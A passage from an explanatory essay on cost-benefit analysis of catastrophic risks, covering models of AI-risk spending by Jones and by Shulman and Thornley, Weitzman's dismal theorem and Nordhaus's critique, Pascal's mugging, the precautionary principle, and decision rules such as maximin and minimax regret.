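Here *η* is the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, *δ* is the risk itself, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of their yearly consumption. Valuing a life at $10 million and dividing by yearly consumption of $56,000 gives a *v* of about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a low value for *η* and 1 per cent as a reasonable benchmark for *δ*, which gives a rough lower bound of 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 per cent of GDP.

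The full model also needs assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, AI has a one-time 1 per cent chance of killing everyone ten years from now. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, as Jones puts it in slides from August 2025. In the model, the best response is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent.

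Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk from 0 to 2 per cent. The average answer was 8.1 per cent of GDP, and the answer was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of runs. These figures leave out people who haven't been born yet. Adding one future generation the size of the present population raises the baseline answer from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

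In a third of the runs, however, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is small or when spending does little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk to 0.1 per cent, or cutting the baseline effectiveness of spending to a fifth, is enough on its own.

The inputs vary widely in quality. The $10 million rests on a large literature, and consumption per person is a published statistic. The 1 per cent risk and the ten-year wait are judgements, with the same problems as the surveys of AI experts. The share of the risk that spending can remove, and how much of it a year's GDP would remove, are guesses with no data behind them. Jones tries different values for both. If a year's GDP removes 20 per cent of the removable risk, the best level of spending is 7.2 per cent of GDP. It rises to 15.8 per cent of GDP when the figure is 50 per cent, then falls to 12.5 per cent when it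 is 80 per cent, because removing the risk then takes less money.

### A problem with the units

The 15.8 per cent figure is inconsistent with the model's own inputs. Jones assumes that when the risk arrives, the average remaining life will be worth about 120 years of consumption, and the model treats consumption and GDP as equal. Cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point is therefore worth 0.25% × 120, or 0.3 of a year's GDP, but in the baseline it costs a whole year's GDP. Removing all the removable risk would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, while spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost nearly 1.6 years' GDP.

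The likely explanation is that the model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income. This makes lives count ten times too much relative to money, which has the same effect as multiplying the risk by ten. With the units matched, spending 8.3 per cent of GDP is best when the risk is 5 per cent, not 0.5 per cent, and spending 15.8 per cent is best when the risk is 10 per cent. At the baseline risk of 1 per cent, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar brings only about 42 cents of benefit. The rough lower bound becomes a single payment of 1.8 per cent of one year's GDP, or about 0.18 per cent a year for a decade.

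This correction doesn't show that spending on AI risk is a waste. The matched model breaks even at an extinction risk of about 2.4 per cent, and many AI researchers give higher figures, though usually over longer periods. Jones's simplest argument is also still valid. At $10 million a life, removing the whole of a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, so even spending 5 per cent of GDP a year for twenty years would be worth it, but only if it removed all of the risk.

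So whether the spending is worthwhile depends mainly on how much it reduces the risk. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs a tenth of a year's GDP, and removing a 1 per cent risk entirely is worth about 1.2 years' GDP, using Jones's value of life. The programme therefore has to remove at least a twelfth of the risk to pay for itself, but under the baseline assumptions it would remove only about a thirtieth. The slides end by proposing a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or $100 billion. As a single payment, that would be worth making if it lowered the risk from 1 per cent to 0.997 per cent. Nobody has shown that it would, but it is much easier to believe than that the larger programme would remove a twelfth of the risk.

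In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praises Jones for taking on the question but points out that it is less clear what the money would be spent on than it was with Covid. Most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how AI is developed, so it is hard to separate safety spending from decisions about how fast to build. Lashkari's slides put total AI investment at about 1 per cent of US GDP at the time, which makes it hard to picture spending 15.8 per cent on safety alone.

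### Pricing a list of measures

Shulman and Thornley avoid part of this problem by starting from a list of things a government could buy. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people.

They base the size of the risk mostly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. Since 5 billion deaths would be at least five-ninths of the world's population, an average American would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

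Their measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, laboratory safety, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. The itemised costs total about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. They think the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

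Cutting the global risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million lives on average. At the low value of $7 million a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything now and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate in US guidance, the benefit is still $646 billion. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a 3 per cent discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which they think more realistic, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

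These are cautious choices about money and lives, so the result depends almost entirely on the 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but that is their judgement and they don't derive it from the individual measures. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. That is about a thirtieth of the risk if the risk is 1.85 per cent a decade, which seems achievable, but about a third if the risk is ten times smaller.

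They have a better argument for the pandemic measures, which doesn't require estimating the chance of an unprecedented event. One study put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the yearly chance is about 1 per cent. Cutting it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost, so the protection against something much worse would come at no extra cost.

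AI has no such record, but it is a small part of the package. About $300 billion of the $320 billion goes to biological threats, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley differ from Jones's baseline mainly in how much they expect spending to reduce the risk. Both analyses start from a risk of around 1 per cent and similar values of life. But in Jones's model, spending $400 billion, about 1.4 per cent of a year's US GDP, would lower the risk by roughly 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from their package. Neither estimate of the reduction is based on evidence. A government that wanted to settle the disagreement would learn more from working out what particular safety measures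 would cost and what each would prevent than from another survey of extinction probabilities.

### The benefits given up

So far *C* has been money. If a safety rule slows AI development, the cost also includes whatever the AI would have produced in the meantime. Jones's 2025 model leaves this out because it takes AI development as given and covers only how much to spend on making it safer. Jones does include it in an earlier model, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), where he asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI's benefits.

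In one version, society must choose between using an advanced AI for ever and never using it. Using it raises income growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk, at the start, that everyone dies. The highest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

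| Value of *γ* | AI raises growth to 10% a year | Same growth, and AI halves the death rate | AI makes everyone infinitely rich, death rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

*Highest extinction risk worth accepting, from Jones's model.*

If *γ* is about 1, people should accept a one in three chance of extinction for faster growth, but if it is 3, they shouldn't accept even a 3 per cent chance for infinite wealth. This is because well-being has an upper limit when *γ* is above 1, and Americans are already fairly close to it. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so with *γ* at 2, infinite income would make each year of life only about a sixth better.

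Medicine changes the result because the ceiling doesn't apply to longer life. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years, and a person who would otherwise die of cancer or heart disease has good reason to accept some risk of dying from AI instead. The acceptable risk rises to more than 25 per cent even when *γ* is 3.

The right value of *γ* is disputed. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) reports that research in finance and macroeconomics puts it between 2 and 5, or higher. But Lashkari notes that studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income imply a *γ* between about 0.3 and 0.8, below even the top row of the table. This is awkward for the approach, because the evidence on what people pay for safety, which supplies the $10 million, also points to a *γ* at which the optimal choice in the model is to risk almost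 everything for the chance of getting rich. Jones finds that implication unappealing and prefers the higher values, which seems sensible, though it means choosing *γ* partly for the result it produces.

The medical result has its own weaknesses. Jones assumes the halved death rate to see what would follow and doesn't estimate it. The model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and Jones acknowledges that this view would lower the acceptable risk.

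The bigger limitation for policy is that hardly anyone has to choose between AI now and no AI ever. A safety rule that delays AI by a year loses one year of its benefits. If AI would halve an annual death rate of 1 per cent, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.5 per cent of the population. Counting lives alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. This test is demanding, but it depends on how much the delay reduces the risk rather than on whether the total risk is above 26.5 per cent.

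A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, changes some of these assumptions. In the version of Jones's model where society can run the AI for a while and then switch it off, growth stops when the AI is switched off. The post instead assumes that the economy keeps growing at 2 per cent without AI. Switching off then sacrifices less growth, and in one case the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. The post also models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause did more good than harm only when extra income kept much of its value and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger reduction. The post warns against taking its numbers too literally, and the same caution applies to all of these models.

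Wolfers discloses in his newsletter that Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, and that Jones wrote both papers before the move. An AI company might welcome the finding that medical progress can justify large risks, and be less keen on the finding that several per cent of GDP should be spent on safety. Jones published his equations and inputs, so readers can check either result, as with the units above.

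### Several catastrophes at once

A government that applies the break-even test separately to AI, pandemics and nuclear war may find that protection against each is worth its price, and still be wrong to buy all three. Martin and Pindyck show why with an example. Suppose two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date unless prevented. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption now and again at that date.

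If *γ* is 2, people would give up as much as 40 per cent of their consumption to prevent one of the catastrophes. Doing so costs 35 per cent, so preventing either one passes a cost-benefit test when a government considers it separately. But once people have paid to prevent one, they are poorer, and each further sacrifice hurts more. Their future is also better than before, so additional protection is worth less to them. Preventing both is better than preventing neither, but the best choice is to prevent exactly one, even though the two are identical.

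Choosing the most valuable project and then working down the list won't always give the best plan either. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the largest benefit compared with its cost. A government that could prevent only one should choose that one, and preventing all three would be better still. But the best plan is to prevent only the second and third. In general, the government has to compare every possible combination.

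Many small projects can cause the same trouble as a few large ones. If society would pay up to 2 per cent of consumption to remove each of many dangers, and removing each one costs 1.5 per cent, it should remove only 17 of them when *γ* is 2, and only 6 when *γ* is 4.

Other catastrophes can also increase the value of preventing a particular one. If nobody is going to prevent the others, people can expect to be poorer, so they have more reason to protect what would be left. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 33 per cent to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only one they faced, and 40 per cent if they also faced the other. An analyst who studies AI risk in isolation may therefore undervalue preventing it.

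These results come from a model in which catastrophes destroy income and kill nobody, so the point about budgets applies to extinction but the numbers don't. If 8 per cent of GDP were the right amount to spend on AI risk taken alone, a government couldn't just add similar shares for engineered pandemics and nuclear war. This doesn't matter much for Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost a total of about 1.4 per cent of one year's GDP over a decade. Nor does it matter for a dam or a dike that protects one area, where Martin and Pindyck think the ordinary test works well. The town council can still assess its dike separately from other projects, as long as the dike doesn't take up a large share of the town's budget.

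## Handling extreme losses and minute probabilities

The town's dike is an easy case because the worst possible flood would cost €400 million. When the worst possible loss is unknown, the average loss may depend mainly on events that nobody has seen. Expected loss is also a poor guide when a probability is so small that only an enormous claimed loss makes the risk worth considering.

### When the worst case sets the average

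A probability distribution has a *fat tail* when the chance of extreme outcomes falls so slowly that they can dominate the average. Height has a thin tail. Phillips-Robins notes that 95 per cent of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3, and nobody has ever reached 9 ft. Share prices have a fat tail, as monthly changes in the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2021 show. If those changes had followed a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, the largest fall would probably have been about 15 per cent and the largest rise about 16 per cent. The largest fall was actually 26 per cent and the largest rise 50 per cent.

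Suppose the loss from a disaster, in billions of euros, lies somewhere between 1 and a cap *L*, with a probability density proportional to 1/*x*². To find the average, multiply each loss by its density and add up the results:

average ≈ ∫ *x* · (1/*x*²) d*x* = ln *L*

Each tenfold band of losses up to the cap, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, contributes about 2.3 to this average. The average is 6.9 with a cap of 1,000 and 13.8 with a cap of a million. Raising the cap from 1,000 to a million therefore halves the break-even probability of any protective measure, even though ordinary disasters are no worse than before.

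Records of past disasters are little help in choosing the cap. Even if the true cap is a million, only about one disaster in 1,000 causes a loss above 1,000, so a record of a hundred disasters has a 90 per cent chance of including none that large.

The cap matters less if the tail falls faster. If the density is proportional to 1/*x*³, the average stays at about 2 whether the cap is 1,000 or a million. If the density is proportional to 1/*x*^1.5, the average is the square root of the cap, so raising the cap from 1,000 to a million raises the average from about 32 to 1,000. A planner who knows only that a tail is fat therefore can't tell whether the expected loss will depend heavily on the cap.

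### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this problem can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis of climate change. His model covers two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. People don't know how much they can consume in the future after climate damage. An extra unit of consumption matters more to them the less they have, and the same *γ* as in Jones's model sets how quickly its value rises as consumption falls.

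The argument depends on assuming that people also don't know how widely the possible futures are spread and have to estimate this from limited evidence.

1. Let *Y* be the logarithm of future consumption, so that a catastrophe is a very negative *Y*. An extra unit of consumption is worth exp(−*γY*), which grows exponentially as *Y* falls.
2. If *Y* follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the chance of a very bad *Y* shrinks faster than exp(−*γY*) grows. The average value of an extra unit is finite.
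3. If people have to estimate the spread, they must average over every spread that fits the evidence, including some very wide ones. This turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail.
4. The chance of a very bad *Y* now shrinks only as a power of *Y*. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite.

On these assumptions, people would give up almost everything they have now to secure a little more in the future. More evidence lowers the probability assigned to the extreme outcomes, but no finite amount changes step 4.

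Step 3 barely changes probabilities near the middle of the distribution but greatly increases them at the edge. An outcome ten standard deviations below the average has a chance of about 1 in 10²³ if people know the spread, but about 1 in a million if they have estimated it from eleven observations.

Weitzman doesn't claim that anyone should pay an infinite amount. He puts a floor under consumption by assuming that people place some large but finite value, *v*, on the survival of civilisation. Like the *v* in Jones's formula, it is a multiple of a person's consumption. The theorem itself says that the average in step 4 grows without limit as *v* does. If *γ* is 2, his assumptions imply that people would pay this share of their consumption to remove a catastrophe with probability *p*:

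*pv* / (1 + *pv*)

In Weitzman's example *p* is 0.5 per cent and *v* is 1,000, so people would pay 83 per cent. With *v* at 100, which he considers roughly right for an ordinary human life, they would pay 33 per cent. With *v* at 10,000 they would pay 98 per cent. Weitzman acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure *v* for a civilisation.

To estimate the chance of extreme warming, Martin Weitzman combined 22 published studies and added a rough allowance for methane and carbon dioxide that warming might release from frozen soils and the seabed. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10 °C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20 °C. He calls these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

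### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

William Nordhaus of Yale, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the theorem applied much less widely than Weitzman suggested. He first made the case in 2009 and developed it further in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

One objection is that the model puts too much value on avoiding near-zero consumption. Without a floor, it implies that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy everything, even if the chance of impact is 10⁻²⁰. Societies don't behave like that. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* reports Nordhaus's observation that the United States was spending $4 million a year on tracking asteroids, when one like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs has a 1 in 100 million chance of arriving each year. That sum isn't obviously too small. Phillips-Robins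 cites the judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction, which makes the expected loss $6 million a year.

Nordhaus also asks whether real tails are fat enough to make the average infinite. In a simplified version of the model, this happens only if *γ* is high compared with the exponent that describes how quickly economic collapses become rarer as they get more severe. He estimated this exponent from falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values from about 2.3 to 4.5. With an exponent of 3, he calculates that *γ* would have to be at least 4, which he thinks is higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

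The margin is probably narrower than that. The exponents he measured describe cumulative frequencies, but his formula needs the exponent of the density, which is one lower. The threshold for *γ* should then be 3, well inside the range of 2 to 5 that Martin and Pindyck report. Past wars and commodity shocks are also weak evidence about how a much hotter planet would affect consumption. Weitzman's argument began with this difficulty of learning about extremes from experience.

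Nordhaus uses an Antarctic ice core to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12 °C. Weitzman's article had already allowed for a limit of this kind, and a limit on temperature doesn't limit the harm, because nobody knows what 10 °C of warming would do to a society. Nordhaus's criticism of how Weitzman used the 22 studies is stronger. Weitzman averaged their upper 5 per cent levels, which gives a small, imprecise study as much influence as a large, precise one. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), which replies to the original version of these criticisms, partly accepts this. But Weitzman thought that the studies were mostly different models rather than repeated measurements, and that even a 2 per cent chance of more than 6.4 °C of warming would be disturbing.

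As Nordhaus points out, the theorem also doesn't evaluate policies. It shows how bad the future might be on average, but a government needs to know how much a particular measure would improve it. If the very largest asteroids were impossible to deflect, for example, they would add nothing to the case for a deflection mission. Cutting emissions does lower the chance of extreme warming, so the tail matters for climate policy, but the size of that reduction is also uncertain.

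Weitzman's main reply is that his critics focus too much on the infinity. An economist can easily remove it by setting a floor or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where the floor or cut is, and no evidence shows where that should be. He says the standard climate models have the same weakness, because they take a formula for the damage from two or three degrees of warming and extend it to much higher temperatures. Changing how the formula combines warming with consumption leads to much stricter limits on emissions, even in a model with no uncertainty. Weitzman (2011) later repeated that he cared far more about these basic ideas than about the mathematics he used to express them.

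### What the theorem leaves for policy

Both economists think an analysis should include extreme outcomes. Weitzman concludes that fat tails favour stronger cuts in emissions than the standard models recommend, but he accepts that his argument can't show how much stronger. A government can therefore use the dismal theorem as a reason to distrust any carbon price from a model that leaves out extreme outcomes, but it can't derive a carbon price from the theorem.

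Nordhaus proposes a practical test of whether the tail matters to a particular decision. Suppose a building code is based only on earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent annual chance, and it therefore bans building within 100 metres of a fault. Planners can repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the distance hardly changes, they can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it rises and then settles, they need to include the tail but can still choose a distance. If it rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, there is no best distance to choose.

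In that last case officials have to decide on other grounds, and should say so. Wagner and Weitzman, in *Climate Change*, call the task "existential risk management" and think benefit-cost analysis is important but may not be enough. Phillips-Robins likewise wants agencies to start with the numbers and then make a case for the policy that doesn't depend on them.

Weitzman also compares the choice to buying fire insurance. If one expert says a house needs full cover and an equally credible one says it doesn't, the owner should lean towards full cover, because being underinsured in a fire is much worse than wasting the premium. This is sensible when both experts are credible. But if a large enough loss can make up for any amount of doubt about the expert, the owner would have to insure against any sufficiently frightening claim.

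### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this worry with a story. An unarmed stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. The stranger asks how unlikely Pascal thinks repayment is, then raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. In the policy version Phillips-Robins describes, merely suggesting that an experiment might end the human race would be enough to stop the experiment.

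The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any general rule for refusing offers like the one made to Pascal has an unwelcome consequence, even though it seems obvious that he should keep his wallet. Their argument starts with a programme that is certain to save one life. Most people would prefer a 99 per cent chance of saving ten lives, and would prefer a 98 per cent chance of saving a hundred to that. Each further programme would save ten times as many lives as the one before, with 99 per cent of the previous chance of success. After 1,400 steps the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in a million. If every programme is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first.

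Someone can accept this conclusion and let tiny probabilities of vast gains dominate their decisions. They can instead reject one of the steps, but then at some point they must refuse even a slightly lower probability in exchange for any increase in the number of lives, however large, which in effect means ignoring small probabilities. Or they can give up *transitivity*, the requirement that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. People who do that can end up trading A for B and B for C, then paying to get A back.

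The problem is less severe if the stakes have a limit. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all is worth less than a hundredth of a life on average. The problem returns in full if a planner also counts everyone who might ever live.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a **probability cut-off**, which treats every risk below some level, say 1 in a million a year, as zero. But the result depends on how the analyst divides up the risk. A laboratory might have ten separate ways of leaking a dangerous pathogen, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 2 million. A regulator who assesses them one at a time will ignore all ten, but one who adds them together will find a chance of 1 in 200,000 and act.

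American law allows something like a cut-off. According to Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has let agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances, and some agencies routinely ignore risks below a fixed probability. Ignoring such risks saves work and does little harm when the possible loss is modest. If the town ignored a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of its €400 million flood, it would overlook an expected loss of €400 a year. If extinction is valued at a loss of $600 trillion, the same cut-off would overlook an expected loss of $600 million a year. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to stop dismissing catastrophic risks merely because they fall below a cut-off. A cut-off that fell as the possible loss grew would be more defensible, but an agency using one would be working with expected losses again.

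**Bounded utility.** Another remedy is to limit how bad any outcome can be, as Weitzman does with his floor. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely undesirable, and Phillips-Robins sets the limit at human extinction. A mugger then cannot raise the stakes beyond the limit.

Close to the upper limit on harm, however, extra deaths add little to the score. Suppose a planner scores harm from 0 to 100 and gives 99 to the death of half of humanity, so the death of everyone can score at most 100. That planner would prefer a 98 per cent chance that everyone dies, which has an expected score of at most 98, to the certain death of half. A higher limit gives more room to distinguish between catastrophes, but it also gives tiny probabilities more influence on the decision.

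**Discounting weakly supported claims.** Phillips-Robins prefers to ask how far a claim should change what people already believed. Suppose past programmes of some kind have had effects that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. Suppose also that the typical error in a new estimate is as large as the estimate itself. If someone claims that a programme will save *x* thousand lives, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best guess is

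*x* / (1 + *x*²) thousand

The best guess is 500 lives for a claim of 1,000, 99 for a claim of 10,000, and just one for a claim of a million. Past a certain point, a bigger promise is worth less, which gives Pascal a convincing reason to refuse the mugger.

The drawback is that a true warning about something unprecedented can look just like a wild claim. The result also depends on the record of past programmes being thin-tailed. If a few of them had saved millions of lives, a large claim would be more credible.

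This remedy and Weitzman's argument deal with different kinds of uncertainty, though they appear to conflict because Weitzman holds that the vaguer the probability of an extreme event, the more seriously people should take it. Weitzman starts from a physical system that people are disturbing, where known processes could cause extreme results and nobody can say how extreme. In the mugging, the only evidence of the danger is someone's claim that it exists.

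### Should risks of ruin be outside cost-benefit analysis?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would exclude risks of *ruin* from cost-benefit analysis. Ruin is harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system, such as human extinction. Because the harm is permanent, they treat it as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. They would require anyone proposing an action that carries such a risk to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

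They also argue that small risks of ruin add up when repeated. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but a society that takes it 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of destroying itself. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable, which goes further than the "one percent doctrine" of American security policy.

The point about repetition is sound, and it is a good reason to judge a policy of accepting such risks as a whole rather than each risk separately. But it doesn't show that every one-off risk is unacceptable. If a society takes a series of risks, starting at 1 in 10,000 and halving each time, the total risk never exceeds 2 in 10,000.

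If ruin is infinitely bad and every option carries some chance of it, they all have the same infinite expected loss, and the only way to choose is to compare the probabilities of ruin. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem partly by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. This is a probability cut-off, though one supported by evidence.

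"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) has a good answer to the complaint that its rule would stop people from crossing the road. A road accident kills a few people and doesn't spread, so ordinary risk management is enough. The paper puts small-scale nuclear power in the same category. It argues that genetically modified crops belong with the risks of ruin, because the modified plants can spread uncontrollably and because engineers bypass the slow local testing of natural selection.

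Weitzman considered the same crops and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that nature has already tried countless combinations of genes, so an artificial one is unlikely to overrun wild species that have survived natural selection. Both sides appeal to natural selection and take fat tails seriously. Taleb and colleagues' rule depends almost entirely on whether a danger counts as a risk of ruin, and that judgement can be as uncertain as the probabilities it is supposed to replace.

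Protective policies can carry risks of ruin too. Phillips-Robins gives the example of missile defence, which might make a nuclear war less deadly or set off the escalation that starts one. Weitzman says that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, perhaps the only fast way to cool it, has fat-tailed problems of its own. Taleb and colleagues agree that protective policies can be dangerous, and warn that an intervention meant to remove one threat is almost certain to have unforeseen consequences. They advise stopping the dangerous activity instead of adding something new to counteract it.

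That is good advice when stopping returns the world to a condition it has long survived, as not releasing a new organism would. It is no help with an asteroid, which people can't stop by doing less. It is also hard to apply to greenhouse gases that are already in the air, since about a third of any carbon dioxide released today will still be there in a century, on figures that Weitzman cites. In such cases a government has to compare one risk of ruin with another, and it needs rough probabilities for both. (Choosing the option with the least bad worst case, or maximin, runs into trouble here as well, because the worst case may be the same for every option.)

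### Telling a serious risk from a story

Officials might hear two warnings, one of a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from a known mechanism and the other of a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe that somebody has made up. They can start by fixing the loss at a conventional figure and checking whether acting is still worth the cost. If the loss is set at $600 trillion, removing the first risk is worth $6 trillion and removing the second is worth $600. If the case for a measure works only when the loss is astronomically larger than that, the officials are in Pascal's position.

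They should then ask whether anyone can check parts of the story separately. Scientists know that frozen soils and the seabed hold a great deal of methane, that warming can release it, and that methane warms the planet. They don't know how much would escape, but they can investigate each step. Pascal can't check anything about the stranger's magic, and an equally good story could point the other way, as with the dropped pencil in the collider debate.

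It also helps to ask what evidence would change the estimate. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, that evidence was further telescope observations. If the person giving a probability can't name any observation that would raise or lower it, officials have little reason to think the probability is based on evidence.

Some risks fall in between, such as an experiment whose dangers are partly understood and that has perhaps a 1 in a million chance of destroying humanity. Removing that risk would be worth $600 million at the conventional figure. That would easily justify the cost of an independent safety review, but it might not justify giving up the experiment.

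## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are disputed

Officials who take a warning seriously may still have to make a decision this year while one expert puts the risk at 2 per cent and another puts it at 50 per cent. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options based on their possible results. Only some rules use probabilities, and different rules can lead to different choices from the same figures.

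### One table of losses

Suppose a government has to decide what to do about a new pesticide. Biologists have worked out how it could build up in the soil and kill the insects that pollinate crops, but they disagree about how likely this is. The government can let farmers use the pesticide freely, ban it, or hedge by licensing it in a few regions and paying for close monitoring of the insects there.

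In the benign future, the pesticide is harmless. In the moderate one, it damages some local insect populations, and in the catastrophic one, pollinator populations collapse wherever farmers have used it. A ban is expensive even in the benign future, because farmers lose crops that the pesticide would have saved.

| Option | Benign | Moderate | Catastrophic | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
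| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 780 |
| Hedge | 10 | 25 | 300 | 300 | 80 |
| Full restriction | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 | 200 |

*Losses in millions of euros.*

The *maximin* rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses are 1,000, 300 and 220, so maximin picks full restriction. Officials can apply it without probabilities or exact losses, as long as they can rank the outcomes from best to worst.

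Because maximin compares only the worst outcomes, it can recommend a policy that reduces the worst loss slightly but greatly increases the losses in other futures. The loss from restriction is 190 greater than the loss from the hedge in the benign future, 175 greater in the moderate one, and 80 smaller in the catastrophic one. If the hedge's worst loss were 221 instead of 300, maximin would still recommend restriction, and the government would risk losing an extra 190 to reduce its worst loss by 1.

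*Regret* is the gap between an option's result in a given future and the best result any option has in that future. If the catastrophe happens, doing nothing loses 1,000 and restriction loses 220, so doing nothing has a regret of 780. The hedge has a regret of 80. Restriction has no regret in that future, but it has a regret of 200 if the pesticide is harmless. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the hedge. This rule also works without probabilities, but officials have to know how large the losses are to subtract one from another.

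The two rules can also differ on which option is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would harm animals that drink the water in all three cases. If the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as 5, treatment loses 5, 5 or 17, and leaving the lake alone loses 12, 0 or 12. Maximin selects leaving the lake alone, because the worst loss is then 12 rather than 17. Minimax regret selects treatment, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for leaving the lake alone. Hansson thinks maximin is the right rule for precaution, since precaution means avoiding the worst. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to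 forgone benefits.

Adding an option that minimax regret would reject can, awkwardly, change its choice among the other options, which cannot happen with maximin. Suppose an insurer offers the government an overpriced policy that would leave it with a loss of 500 in the benign and moderate futures but only 20 in the catastrophic one. Neither rule would choose this policy. But the lowest available loss in the catastrophic future is now 20, so the hedge's largest regret rises from 80 to 280. Restriction's largest regret is still 200, so minimax regret switches from the hedge to restriction.

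Expected loss needs probabilities, though people may not have to agree on them very closely. Let the moderate future have a 20 per cent chance and the catastrophic one a chance *p*, with the benign future taking up the rest. The expected losses are:

- doing nothing: 8 + 1,000*p*
- the hedge: 13 + 290*p*
- full restriction: 200 + 20*p*

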